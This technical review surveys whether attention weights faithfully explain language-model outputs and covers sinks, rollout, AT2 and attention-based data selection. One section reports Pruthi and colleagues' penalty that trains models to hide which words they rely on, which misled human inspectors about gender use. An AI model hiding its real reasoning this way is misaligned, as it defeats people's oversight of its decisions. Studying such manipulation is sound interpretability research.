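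Serrano and Smith tested models that sorted questions by topic or predicted the ratings of reviews, with five or ten classes. Some models applied attention to all the words at once, and others applied it first to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. They began by deleting a single weight. Deleting the largest weight nearly always changed the output more than deleting a random one, and most exceptions occurred when the two weights were close. But the difference in effect was often tiny, even when the weights were 0.4 apart. In the sentence-level models with recurrent encoders, deleting the largest weight changed the predicted class in only about 9% to 14% of examples, although these models usually had ten or fewer sentences to attend to. Redundancy may be part of the reason, since several sentences in a question about sport can each reveal the topic.

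They then deleted weights one at a time until the predicted class changed. A ranking that puts the important items first should need few deletions. They compared four orders: random, by attention weight, by the gradient of the output with respect to each weight, and by the product of weight and gradient.

Deleting items in order of attention weight changed predictions with fewer deletions than a random order, but often took many more than ordering by gradient. For every model with an encoder, the examples where the gradient needed fewer deletions outnumbered those where attention did by at least 1.6 to 1. In ten of those 16 models, the gradient needed fewer in more than half of all examples. Many predictions changed only after a large share of the items had been deleted, far more than the few with high attention weights.

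This is stronger evidence than a low correlation because it does not assume that gradients measure importance correctly. If a prediction changes after three deletions in one order but only after ten in another, the second order does not put the smallest decisive set first. Serrano and Smith noted that their gradient orders may not find the smallest set either.

The results again depended on the encoder. When it could mix each word only with its two neighbours on either side, predictions changed after far fewer deletions. With no encoder, attention did as well as the gradient or better, although multiplying the two often required fewer deletions still. Serrano and Smith concluded that attention "noisily predicts" importance but is not a fail-safe indicator. They tested only the final attention layer of text classifiers and warned that the multi-headed attention in transformers might behave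 differently.

### Whether the model needs its attention

If a model works about as well without its learned attention weights, those weights are unlikely to explain much. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore retrained the classifiers with every attention weight fixed at the same value. F1 fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes notes, from 0.938 to 0.899 on anaemia and from 0.902 to 0.879 on IMDB. It fell by less than 0.01 on single-sentence film reviews and both news tasks. They dropped the news tasks from the rest of their study, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". One of those tasks, classifying baseball and hockey posts, had the lowest correlations in Jain and Wallace's study.

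Wiegreffe and Pinter also checked whether a trained model's attention weights could help a different model. They built a small network that processes each word without access to its neighbours, and combined its outputs using attention weights from outside the network. The table shows the F1 scores.

| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
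| Learned by the small network | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Trained BiLSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

This experiment is the closest in the debate to a training pipeline, since one model's attention guides another's learning and uniform weights serve as a control. The BiLSTM's weights beat uniform weights on every dataset, and also beat the weights the small network learned on its own. Wiegreffe and Pinter took this as evidence that trained attention contains some measure of word importance that doesn't depend on the model.

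However, the small network received the BiLSTM's weights during testing as well as training. The BiLSTM had processed each test example in full, so its weights could give the small network contextual information. A language model trained on attention-weighted data receives no such weights after training.

Useful attention weights may also be unfaithful, and a scoring model's accuracy doesn't show whether its weights will be useful to another model. On IMDB, the adversarial model classified reviews about as well as the original, with an F1 of 0.905. But the small network scored only 0.700 when guided by the adversarial model's weights, far below the 0.863 it scored with uniform weights.

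Attention weights also depend partly on chance. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight copies of each model from different random starting points. The copies' attention weights were similar on the single-sentence reviews but varied widely on notes from patients without diabetes.

### Little attention to words the model still uses

A pipeline that discards tokens with low weights needs more than the first premise. It also needs the converse, that a model makes little use of the tokens it gives little weight. Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, trained models that break this rule. They chose a set of words $I$ that a model needs for its task and added a penalty for attending to them:

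$$R = -\lambda \log\Big(1 - \sum_{i \in I} \alpha_i\Big)$$

The penalty is zero when those words get no attention, and it grows without limit as their share approaches one. Pruthi and colleagues used four classification tasks. The first was to tell surgeons from other physicians by their biographies, in a dataset where the researchers had made gender a strong clue. The second was to identify a person's gender from a biography, with labels that depended only on the pronouns. The third was to judge the sentiment of a film review followed by an irrelevant sentence from Wikipedia, and the chosen words were the whole review. The fourth was to predict graduate admissions from reference letters, where the chosen words gave the student's rank and percentile.

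The table shows the results for BERT, with attention averaged over heads. The column "Without the words" gives the accuracy of models trained on texts with the chosen words removed or anonymised.

| Task | Without the words | Normal training: accuracy | Attention on the words | With penalty: accuracy | Attention on the words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 95.0% | 97.2% | 13.9% | 97.2% | under 0.001% |
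| Gender | 72.8% | 100% | 80.8% | 99.9% | under 0.001% |
| Sentiment | 50.4% | 90.8% | 59.0% | 90.6% | under 0.001% |
| Admissions | 68.2% | 74.7% | 2.6% | 75.2% | under 0.01% |

A model that ignored the film review could do no better than chance, so BERT must have used the review while giving it almost no attention. Smaller models could not always do this. On the sentiment task, the penalised BiLSTM's accuracy fell from 76.9% to 61.0%, and Pruthi and colleagues suspected that it had too few parameters to classify accurately while giving the review so little attention.

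The smaller models used at least two workarounds. In the BiLSTM, information from the chosen words had already spread to neighbouring hidden states. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on the pronouns to zero, the BiLSTM still identified gender correctly more than 99% of the time. A model without an encoder could not spread information between words, and the same change reduced its accuracy to about 50%. It had instead learned much longer vectors for the pronouns, which made up for their low weights.

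Attention was harder to manipulate in translation without reducing translation quality. Pruthi and colleagues penalised attention to the source words that corresponded to each translated word, and a strong penalty reduced that attention from 20.6% to 1.1%. The BLEU score, which measures overlap with a reference translation, fell from 24.4 to 20.6 but stayed above the 18.5 of a model with uniform attention.

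The manipulated weights also misled people. Three graduate students looked at the occupation model's attention on 50 biographies. They judged that gender had influenced 66% of the predictions when they saw the original weights and none when they saw the manipulated ones, though the model was just as accurate and still relied on gender. The study was very small, but the students agreed almost perfectly.

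Ordinary training includes no such penalty, so these results don't show that attention weights in normally trained models are misleading about which inputs the models use. Pruthi and colleagues claim more narrowly that any insight from attention depends on knowing the model's training objective. A team knows this objective if it trained its own scoring model, but may not if it downloaded one. A pipeline that includes attention weights in its own training objective could also create similar pressures unintentionally.

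### Words that count against the prediction

Even when a model depends on a highly weighted word, the word may be pushing the output down. Using their sign test, Liu and colleagues found this in 28% to 40% of cases with raw attention. In all, they tested nine explanation methods across nine datasets, and every method made some errors of this kind. Error rates for a single method could also vary widely between models. Integrated gradients got the direction of a word's effect wrong in 4% of cases on a model that answers questions about images, and in 23% on a convolutional text classifier.

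Liu and colleagues also multiplied attention by the gradient's size alone, which leaves every score positive. The error rates still fell, to 15% on Yelp reviews, 7% on news topics and 25% on questions about images. Since no score had changed sign, the improvement must have come from ranking a different word first. Raw attention often gives the top rank to a word that works against the prediction, even when a more suitable word is available.

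Standard tests of faithfulness don't reveal these errors. When Liu and colleagues grouped examples by how often an explanation had the wrong sign, sufficiency scores were nearly the same in every group. A pipeline could therefore pass a sufficiency test and still credit words that lowered the scoring model's output. Liu and colleagues admit that the change in confidence after removing a word is an imperfect guide to the word's effect, so they averaged over three ways of removing words. They don't conclude that attention is meaningless as an explanation.

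### Training attention to be more faithful

In Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, the proposed reason why shuffled weights make so little difference is that the hidden states are too similar. A little algebra makes the point clear. Let $\bar{h}$ be the average hidden state of a text, and let $d_i$ be the difference between $h_i$ and that average. Because the weights sum to one,

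$$c = \sum_i \alpha_i (\bar{h} + d_i) = \bar{h} + \sum_i \alpha_i d_i$$

Attention affects only the second term. If the hidden states are nearly identical, every $d_i$ is small and the sum is close to $\bar{h}$ whatever the weights are. Mohankumar and colleagues measured similarity as the average cosine between each hidden state and the mean, which is 1 when all the hidden states point the same way. In ordinary LSTMs, this average ranged from 0.43 to 0.77 across their datasets.

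They then added this measure to the training loss as a penalty, so the model learned more varied hidden states. On IMDB, similarity fell from 0.69 to 0.08, while accuracy fell only from 89.5% to 88.5%. Shuffling the attention weights now changed the output, and the weights agreed better with gradients.

The new training also moved attention to more sensible words. In the ordinary models, punctuation received 28.6% of the attention on Yelp reviews and 34.0% on Amazon reviews, although it made up only about 11% of the tokens. In the new models, it received very little. People preferred the new model's attention as an explanation in 72% of Yelp examples and 99% of examples from the simplest bAbI task. That preference is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but evidence that they are faithful has to come from the shuffling and gradient results.

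Tutek and Šnajder tried to keep each hidden state close to its own word. One of their methods penalises the squared distance between the hidden state and the word's embedding. On IMDB, the ordinary model scored 88.3 F1 and the modified model 87.1. Shuffling the attention weights lowered those scores by 13.4 and 43.3 points respectively. The modified model therefore depends far more on where its attention goes. This doesn't show that the attention is on the right words, and Tutek and Šnajder say that their changes are not enough to guarantee faithfulness.

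In preliminary experiments, they also found that the benefit shrank as they added layers. With three layers, shuffling lowered the ordinary IMDB model's score by only 1.4 points and the modified model's by 21.3. The deeper networks could apparently compensate for misplaced attention more easily, which makes the result less likely to hold for models with dozens of layers.

Another approach corrects the weights instead of the hidden states. In *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021) rescaled attention weights using context-independent information about each word that the model learns for the task. This improved faithfulness scores across five encoders and five datasets without reducing accuracy, and the rescaled weights did better than three widely used explanation methods.

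All of these repairs require changing how the scoring model is trained, so a pipeline that reads raw attention weights from an ordinary language model gets none of the benefit. At most, the results show that training can strengthen or weaken the link between attention and output.

### Using a method built for the purpose

Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, asked what the debate was for. They observed that most of these papers aimed to find which input words mattered most to a prediction, and that the intended user was a model developer who needs faithful answers. Gradient, propagation and removal methods exist for that purpose and usually account for the whole computation from input words to output, while an attention weight describes one point in the middle. Bastings and Filippova found it ironic that researchers judged attention by comparing it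 with gradients, since researchers who accept gradients as the standard could simply use them.

This argument holds even if attention is a fairly good guide to importance, because there would still be no reason to prefer it to a better one. A defender of attention could reply that it takes less computation. Bastings and Filippova answered that a gradient takes one line of code and one backward pass through the network, which they called "still extremely efficient". That is true of a small classifier. For large language models, however, Cohen-Wang and colleagues report that the extra computation and memory are considerable, so there is more reason to look for a shortcut when scoring millions of examples.

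Bastings and Filippova acknowledge that the alternatives to attention have faults too, and do not endorse a particular method. They also accept that attention may be useful for other aims, such as helping people finish a task faster. But their challenge applies directly to a pipeline that weights tokens by their effect on a scoring model, because such a pipeline has the aim they discuss.

### Where the two sides agree

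The titles of the two best-known papers suggest more disagreement than there is. Wiegreffe and Pinter claim only that earlier work had not ruled attention out as an explanation, not that it is faithful. They write that their own adversarial models should give pause to anyone looking for "one true, faithful interpretation" of a model. Jain and Wallace reported that attention worked much better with simple encoders and allowed that several explanations of a prediction might be valid. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) notes that both sides relied mainly on experiments and that neither had definitive theoretical support.

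The theoretical debate remains unsettled. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, argue that the formal arguments against attention in transformers are incorrect. They compute "efficient attention", which isolates the components of the attention weights that have an effect, and report that it provides minimally necessary and sufficient conditions for predicting the output in language tasks that depend on context. This defends attention as explanation, but only for a processed version of the weights in models where attention plays an explanatory role. The pipelines described so far use raw weights, and usually nobody has checked what role those weights play.

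How well attention explains a model's output depends on the task as well as the model. Bastings and Filippova cite Vashishth and colleagues (2019), who found that random attention weights barely affected text classification, while uniform weights badly damaged translation. Findings from classifiers may therefore understate how well attention explains outputs in tasks that depend on it. Even in translation, though, gradient-based methods matched words between the two languages better than attention did in a study by Ding and colleagues (2019), which Bastings and Filippova also cite.

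Whether attention counts as an explanation also depends on how explanation is defined. Wiegreffe and Pinter argue that if an explanation only has to be plausible, finding other weights that give the same prediction is no objection, and human judges have to decide whether it is plausible. If it has to be faithful, they accept that looking for very different weights that give the same prediction is a fair test, provided that a trained model produces them.

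Both sides can therefore accept that whether attention weights identify what a model uses depends on the model, the task and the definition. Pipeline designers can't take the first two premises for granted, so they have to test them on the scoring model and the kind of text they intend to use.

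## Where attention goes in large language models, and attempts to correct it

The classifiers in the 2019 debate had one attention layer and one weight per word, whereas large language models have hundreds or thousands of heads. Researchers have since found several systematic reasons why a heavily weighted token may have little influence. Most of these reasons suggest a correction, but some corrections work much better than others.

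### Attention sinks

Much of a language model's attention goes to the first token, whatever that token is. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023) measured the attention from the last position to the first token in 256 texts of 4,096 tokens. Outside the bottom two layers, the first token often received more than half of that position's attention on average. In *From Attention to Activation* (2024), a newly trained GPT-2 model put 46% of all its attention on the first token. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, lists similar patterns in multimodal models, vision transformers and mixture-of-experts models.

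The usual explanation is that the softmax makes a head's weights sum to one even when no token matches its query well. This happens often in heads that respond to only one kind of word. Suppose ten tokens are visible and all of them match the query badly, with scaled dot products of −5. The softmax gives each a weight of 0.10, as it would if all ten had the same high score. A model can avoid spreading weight over poor matches by learning to give one token a high score whenever a head has no good match. If that token's value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing to the output.

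The GPT-2 experiment tested this explanation by training a second model with an extra 1 in the denominator of the softmax. With $s_{ij}$ for the scaled dot product,

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(s_{ij})}{1 + \sum_{n \le i} \exp(s_{in})}$$

The weights no longer have to sum to one. In the example above, each token now gets about 0.006, and the ten together get 0.06. The share of attention on the first token fell from 46% to 4%. In another run, the researchers kept the ordinary softmax but lifted the mask from the first ten tokens so that they could all attend to one another. A sink still formed, but on the fifth token. It therefore seems that the softmax causes the sink and the mask usually places it on the first token. Under the mask, every later token can attend to the first, but the first can attend only to itself, so its representation never depends on the rest of the text.

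*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports measurements on LLaMA3-8B that fit this account. The first token's value vector is much shorter than those of other tokens. Its key is also short, which would normally make its dot products with the queries small, but it points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the token still gets a large weight.

Sinks also appear to be useful. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, argue that sinks keep a model from over-mixing, in which repeated averaging across layers blends the tokens' representations together. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that some tasks, in which the model should act only when a trigger appears, can't be done without a sink. Pipelines that read softmax attention will therefore probably keep encountering sinks.

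The simplest correction is to drop the sink token from the scores. If the pipeline then rescales each head's remaining weights to sum to one, an idle head, with nearly all its weight on the sink, counts as much in the average as a busy one. Suppose a busy head puts 0.20 of its weight on the sink, 0.60 on the number "21" and 0.20 on other words, while an idle head puts 0.98 on the sink, 0.015 on a comma and 0.005 on "21". Dropping the sink and averaging the two heads gives "21" a score of about 0.30 and the comma 0.0075. Rescaling each head before averaging gives "21" a score of 0.50 and the comma 0.375.

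Shares that always sum to one also hide cases in which nothing in the text mattered. A model may answer a question from what it learned in training and ignore the documents it was given. One of the methods in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) allows for this by labeling every passage as covered by the model's own knowledge when no deletion lowers the probability of the response.

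Dropping the sink may discard useful information. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) altered sink tokens' values and the attention to them in vision transformers, to separate sinks that add almost nothing from sinks that make a contribution shared across positions. Attention patterns alone can't distinguish the two. *BOS Summary* (2026), a paper on vision-language models, cites an analysis in which the sink carries structured information about the whole input and affects the output. The paper also notes that these models form sinks on uninformative image patches, which a rule that drops only the first token would miss.

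### Weighting by the value vector

A more general correction multiplies each weight by the length of the token's value vector after the head's output matrix has transformed it:

$$s_{ij} = \alpha_{ij} \, \|\tilde{v}_j\|$$

A sink with a short value vector then gets a low score without a special rule, while a sink that contributes something keeps its score. This score is Cunningham and Muça Cirone's contribution share without the cosine or the division by the length of the output.

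In the earlier three-token example, the weights were 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 and the values 0.05, 2.0 and −3.0. The corrected scores are 0.035, 0.40 and 0.30. The first token drops from first place to last, which matches its small leave-one-out effect. Across the six partial inputs, the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs rises from 0.20 to 0.60. Gradient times value does better, at 0.94, because it also keeps the third token's negative sign.

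The correction needs little extra computation because the model already computes the value vectors. But the correction describes only what one head adds to one position in one layer.

### Position in a long text

Even without an attention sink, the causal mask gives early tokens more total attention. If every position in a 500-token text spreads its weight evenly over the tokens it can attend to, the first token receives 1 from itself, 1/2 from the second position, 1/3 from the third and so on, for a total of 6.8. The 250th token receives 0.70 and the last 0.002. A pipeline that adds up received attention can divide each token's sum by the corresponding total to remove the difference due to the mask alone.

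Models also learn preferences for certain positions. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) describes the "lost in the middle" effect, in which models retrieve information from the middle of a long text much less accurately than from its beginning or end. Researchers have seen this in models that accept from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. One way to correct attention scores for position is to place the same neutral passage at each position, measure the attention it gets there, and subtract that amount from the scores of real passages.

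Whether to calibrate attention scores depends on what they are for. If a model really does make less use of the middle of its context, low attention there may correctly reflect how little that text influences the output, and calibration would make the scores less faithful. Calibrated scores may still be a better guide to which passages are relevant, which would make them useful for labeling evidence but not for identifying what drove the scoring model's output.

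Moving attention to certain tokens also does not necessarily change what the model does. The same paper raised the attention on function tokens, which include punctuation marks, by 16–24%. This had no effect on GPT-2 or LLaMA-1B, and preliminary evidence suggested that it harmed LLaMA-3B. On OPT-1.3B, the effect varied with distance and was about zero overall. The rate at which attention degraded also did not predict how accurately different models retrieved information.

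### Rollout and flow

Attention weights in upper layers apply to positions that already mix information from many tokens, so *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) proposes two ways to trace that mixture back to the input.

Attention rollout multiplies the layers' attention tables together. Each layer adds its attention output to what the position already held, so rollout first mixes the table $A^{(\ell)}$, averaged over heads, with the identity matrix $I$:

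$$\tilde{A}^{(\ell)} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(\ell)} + I\big), \qquad R = \tilde{A}^{(L)} \cdots \tilde{A}^{(2)} \tilde{A}^{(1)}$$

The entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of position *i* in the top layer that rollout traces back to input token *j*.

A two-layer model might read "not good" and a full stop, and classify the text from the position of the full stop. In the first layer, the position of "good" puts 0.80 of its attention on "not" and 0.20 on itself, while the full stop puts 0.10 on "not", 0.10 on "good" and 0.80 on itself. In the second layer, the full stop puts 0.10 on "not", 0.80 on "good" and 0.10 on itself. These last-layer weights make "good" look eight times as important as "not", even though much of the information at the position of "good" came from "not".

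After the mixing step, the full stop's second-layer weights are 0.05, 0.40 and 0.55. Rollout follows each back through the first layer:

$$\begin{aligned} R_{\text{not}} &= 0.05 \times 1 + 0.40 \times 0.40 + 0.55 \times 0.05 \approx 0.24 \\ R_{\text{good}} &= 0.40 \times 0.60 + 0.55 \times 0.05 \approx 0.27 \end{aligned}$$

The two words are now nearly level, and the full stop itself gets the remaining 0.50.

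Attention flow treats the same numbers as pipe capacities and calculates how much could flow from the output position to each input token. The narrowest pipe on a route limits the flow along it. "Not" gets 0.05 directly, 0.40 through "good" and 0.05 through the full stop, for a total of 0.50. "Good" gets 0.40 and 0.05, for a total of 0.45. Flow therefore ranks "not" above "good", the reverse of rollout's ranking.

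Both methods assume that half of each position's content carries over from the layer below, and neither accounts for value vectors, feed-forward networks or the sign of a contribution. Rollout also exaggerates attention sinks. Suppose every later position puts half its attention on the first token in each of 32 layers. Because rollout averages the attention weights with the identity matrix, a quarter of the remaining share moves to the first token at every layer. After 32 layers the share left elsewhere is 0.75^32, or about 0.0001, so rollout would trace 99.99% of the output to the first token.

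### Heads that retrieve and heads that don't

Attention heads differ in how well their weights show which tokens matter, as the football example showed. Wu and colleagues, cited by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, identified "retrieval heads" that copy information from the text. *RCStat* (2025) compared heads in layer 15 of a model on a question with a numerical answer. The best head focused on the tokens of the correct number, while the worst spread its attention over mostly irrelevant tokens. Averaging over the heads gave a reasonable result but also highlighted several unrelated tokens.

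Few attention heads are useful for tracing a model's answers to their sources. *MultAttnAttrib* (2026) scored every head in several vision-language models for this use, on a scale from 0 to 1 within each model. The models had between 480 and 1,536 heads each, of which at most 23 scored above 0.6 for images and at most 12 for text. The method uses only the top eight heads, selected with 90 test items. On three further models, it beat asking the model to name its sources by 0.100 to 0.145 on the combined score.

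Choosing heads by how sensible their attention looks is riskier. *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) confirmed that some heads attend to linguistically relevant words and that strengthening this attention improves translation. But a head's average attention to those words poorly predicted how well the model performed, possibly because several heads serve the same function.

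How much these differences hurt a plain average depends on the model. In *ContextCite*, Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024) used attention averaged over all heads and layers to find the sentences that had led a model to its response. They tested it on up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets, two of question answering and one of news summaries, and compared it with a linear model fitted to random ablations of each example. Averaged attention came close to the ablation method on Llama-3-8B but did quite poorly on Phi-3-mini. The weights themselves don't show which kind of model a user has, so someone building a pipeline can't assume that a check of averaged attention on one model holds for another.

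### Learning which heads to trust

AT2, short for Attribution with Attention, replaces the equal weighting of heads with a learned one. Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced it in April 2025. Let $a_i^{(\ell,h)}$ be the attention that head *h* of layer $\ell$ gives to part *i* of the input, averaged over the tokens of the response. The score of that part is

$$s_i = \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \theta_{\ell h} \, a_i^{(\ell,h)}$$

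Each head has one coefficient $\theta_{\ell h}$, so Llama 3.1 8B has 1,024 of them. If they are all equal, AT2 reduces to plain averaging.

Suppose one attention head puts a weight of 0.6 on passage A and 0.2 on passage B, while another puts 0.1 on A and 0.7 on B. Averaging the two heads ranks B first, 0.45 to 0.35. Multiplying the first head's weights by a coefficient of 2 and the second's by 0.1, then adding them, ranks A first, 1.21 to 0.47. Coefficients can also be negative, so an AT2 score, unlike a raw attention weight, can mark a passage as counting against the response.

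AT2 learns its coefficients from ablations. For each training example, Cohen-Wang and colleagues randomly remove input tokens 32 times, blocking attention to the removed tokens in every layer, and record how probable the original response remains. AT2 predicts the result of each ablation by adding up the scores of the remaining tokens. Training starts with equal coefficients and adjusts them to raise the correlation between these predictions and the log-odds of the response. With 2,000 examples, this takes about 64,000 forward passes. Once trained, AT2 can score new examples without ablations.

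They tested AT2 on Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, which answered questions about documents or summarised them. They also tested it on a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, tracing its final answers back to its intermediate reasoning. Each dataset supplied 400 test examples. On both top-5 drop and LDS, AT2 consistently beat averaged attention and the gradient, and it did about as well as fitting a separate linear model to many ablations of each example. This held even on Phi-3.5-mini, where averaging again did badly. In the football example, plain averaging gave its highest score to a seemingly arbitrary token, while AT2 and a method with 256 ablations both highlighted words related to the kicker's field goals.

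AT2 was also fast. Even when the researchers had to recompute attention weights that the software had not stored, it took less than half the time of a forward pass and an eighth of the time of a backward pass. Coefficients learned on a general set of instructions worked about as well as those learned on the task itself. On 4,000 questions, using AT2 to cut irrelevant passages from the input improved answers more than using averaged attention or 32 ablations per question.

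Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out two limits. AT2 misses interactions between tokens because it adds up separate scores. Attention also reflects the model's whole prediction, not just the word it generates. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both, and the attention weights are the same whichever word it generates.

### Follow-ups in 2026

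*Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (Kang, Han and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to models that reason about images. The method divides an image into regions, ablates random sets of regions, and learns one coefficient per head from 2,000 examples. The table shows the paper's averages over five kinds of task for one model, Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking. AttnLRP is a relevance propagation method, and TAM works from the model's intermediate activations.

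| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
| Input gradient | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| AttnLRP | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| TAM | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Learned head coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

The LDS figures for the other three models were nearly the same, at 0.40 to 0.41 for averaged attention, 0.62 to 0.64 for the gradient and 0.70 for learned coefficients.

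Random scores should have a correlation near zero, but here they reach 0.31. This is probably because the random scores are all positive, so their sum rises with the number of regions that remain, as does the probability of the original response. Averaged attention is never negative either, so its correlation is inflated in the same way. Its advantage over chance is then closer to 0.09 than to 0.40.

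The learned coefficients transferred less well here than in the text experiments. An estimator trained on one kind of task had an LDS of 0.70 to 0.74 on that kind and 0.53 to 0.65 on the others, though training on a mixture closed the gap. Its predictions stayed accurate throughout reasoning that led to correct answers, but became less accurate after about the first fifth of reasoning that led to wrong answers. This may be partly because Kang and colleagues trained the estimator only on examples that the model answered correctly. The drop in accuracy matters for preference data, where half of the responses were rejected.

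*Learning to Explain* (Mihaila, 2026) goes further and trains a small neural network to turn attention patterns into token scores. The extra complexity may not be necessary, because Kang and colleagues also tried deeper networks and found a linear model just as accurate.

In *Jevidence*, Cheng, Geuter and colleagues (2026) adapted AT2 to language models that work as classifiers, choosing from a list of answers without writing any text. Their method, Jevidence, learns coefficients that predict leave-one-out effects, and uses attention from several positions at the end of the prompt. They tested it on 3,279 questions by checking whether the top-ranked sentence or table row was one that human annotators had marked as evidence. The table gives the percentage of hits for three ordinary models and for versions of them fine-tuned as classifiers. Random ranking scores 9.9%.

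| Model | Attention from last token | Attention from last four tokens | AT2 | Leave-one-out | Jevidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 16.6 | 80.9 | 41.5 | 62.9 | 88.9 |
| Gemma-4-31B, fine-tuned | 15.6 | 76.4 | 54.9 | 78.4 | 90.3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 16.2 | 13.5 | 45.3 | 73.2 | 77.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, fine-tuned | 23.5 | 12.6 | 67.3 | 80.4 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 17.8 | 14.7 | 41.6 | 66.3 | 73.8 |
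| Qwen3.5-4B, fine-tuned | 64.9 | 45.3 | 76.2 | 77.1 | 88.8 |

These figures measure agreement with people, so they concern plausibility. Jevidence can therefore beat leave-one-out, even though it learns to predict that measure. Leave-one-out misses evidence that appears twice in a document, while attention may still pick out either copy. Jevidence also found the marked evidence better than leave-one-out did on questions that the model got wrong. This is useful for labeling evidence, but it could be quite misleading as an explanation of why the model answered wrongly.

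The table also shows that small choices can change the results substantially. Adding three positions to the last one makes attention a good guide instead of a poor one on the Gemma models, without any training, but makes it slightly or much worse on the Qwen models. AT2 scored only 27.7% to 43.3% on the four Gemma-based models until Cheng and colleagues restricted it to layers in which a token can attend to the whole text, rather than only the 1,024 tokens before it. Even Jevidence could be sensitive to the number of positions used. On financial questions with the fine-tuned 27-billion-parameter Qwen model, it scored 69.3% using eight earlier positions and 93.5% using seven.

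### What correction buys

Each correction that doesn't use ablations fixes only one problem. Dropping the attention sink doesn't address uninformative heads, weighting by value norms doesn't recover the sign of a token's contribution, and attention rollout can amplify a sink. These corrections take little computation and are probably better than raw weights in the cases they were designed for, but they can't be used to check whether the corrected scores are faithful on a pipeline's own scoring model.

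Learned coefficients do much better because they are trained to predict the results of ablation. The evidence that a token matters comes from removing tokens, and attention is used to predict the result with little compute. The scores therefore have the same problems as ablation, including the model's odd behaviour on texts with half their words missing. AT2's success does not support pipelines that use raw or averaged weights, since averaging was one of the methods it beat.

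AT2 still saves many forward passes on a large dataset. Ablating each of a million examples 32 times would take 32 million passes. AT2 would take fewer than 564,000, with 64,000 for training and less than half a pass for each example. It saves nothing on datasets of fewer than 2,000 examples, because training itself uses 2,000 examples.

Each set of coefficients applies to one model, and MadryLab, the group behind AT2, publishes a separate set for each model it covers. Fine-tuning can change what attention reveals. It raised the hit rate of last-token attention from 17.8% to 64.9% on the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model but made almost no difference on the large Gemma model. A pipeline that scores data with the same model it is training would therefore have to check its coefficients against new ablations during training. Ten complete recalibrations would take only 640,000 passes, so the compute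 required is a weak reason to skip them.

A pipeline would also need ablations that measure changes in the right output. AT2 learns to predict the probability of a sentence the model wrote, but a reward model produces a quality score. The attention heads that help predict that probability may not help predict the score.

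## Choosing training examples by attention

A pipeline that only selects whole examples can tolerate more error in its attention scores than one that weights single tokens, because mistakes about individual tokens may average out within a document. Its ranking of documents also doesn't have to reflect what the scoring model uses, as long as training on the top documents improves the new model. Researchers have tested that improvement directly for several selectors, but their experiments seldom separate the effect of attention from the effect of the rest of the method.

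### Attention across long distances

Training on long documents does little for a model's use of long contexts if the model can predict each page from the one before. *LongAttn* therefore looks for documents whose distant parts depend on one another. It cuts papers, books and code into windows of *L* = 32,768 tokens and runs each window through the first layer of a Llama 3.1 model. For every position *i*, it adds up the attention weights on tokens at least *k* = 8,192 positions back, then averages these sums over the window:

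$$\text{DS} = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{i=k+1}^{L} \ \sum_{j=1}^{i-k} \alpha_{ij}$$

A second term, DU, is minus the variance of those long-distance weights, so it falls when a few tokens take most of the attention. LongAttn standardises both terms across the dataset, to a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one, and adds them with half weight on the second:

$$\text{Score} = z(\text{DS}) + 0.5 \, z(\text{DU})$$

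The first layer takes about 1/32 of the computation of a full pass through the 8-billion-parameter model, and attention sinks are weaker there than in deeper layers. But using the first layer limits what the weights can measure. In that layer, a token's query and key come from its own embedding, before attention has mixed in any context. Llama models encode position by rotating the queries and keys, so the dot product of two tokens depends only on which tokens they are and how far apart they are. The dot product of "bank" with "river" 10,000 tokens earlier is the same in a novel as in a financial report. In principle, one could calculate DS from a list of the document's tokens and a fixed table of values for every pair of tokens at every distance.

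DS is therefore a statistic about vocabulary and spacing. It may detect that a surname or a variable name recurs across chapters, but it is unlikely to detect that the last chapter answers a question from the first in different words. First-layer weights avoid the mixing problem of later layers because each still refers to a single word, but they don't show whether later layers use that word.

Attention that ignores content can also score well. If every position attends equally to all the tokens available to it, DS is about 0.40 out of a possible 0.75, and DU is close to zero, its best value, because the weights hardly vary. If a single position gives 1,000 distant tokens a total weight of 0.40, the variance is zero when the weight is spread evenly and 0.00016 when it all goes to the one line that defines a variable. The second case therefore scores lower, although it looks much more like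 a real dependency. The variance term is meant to stop single tokens, such as a sink, from dominating the score, but using the first layer already reduces that problem.

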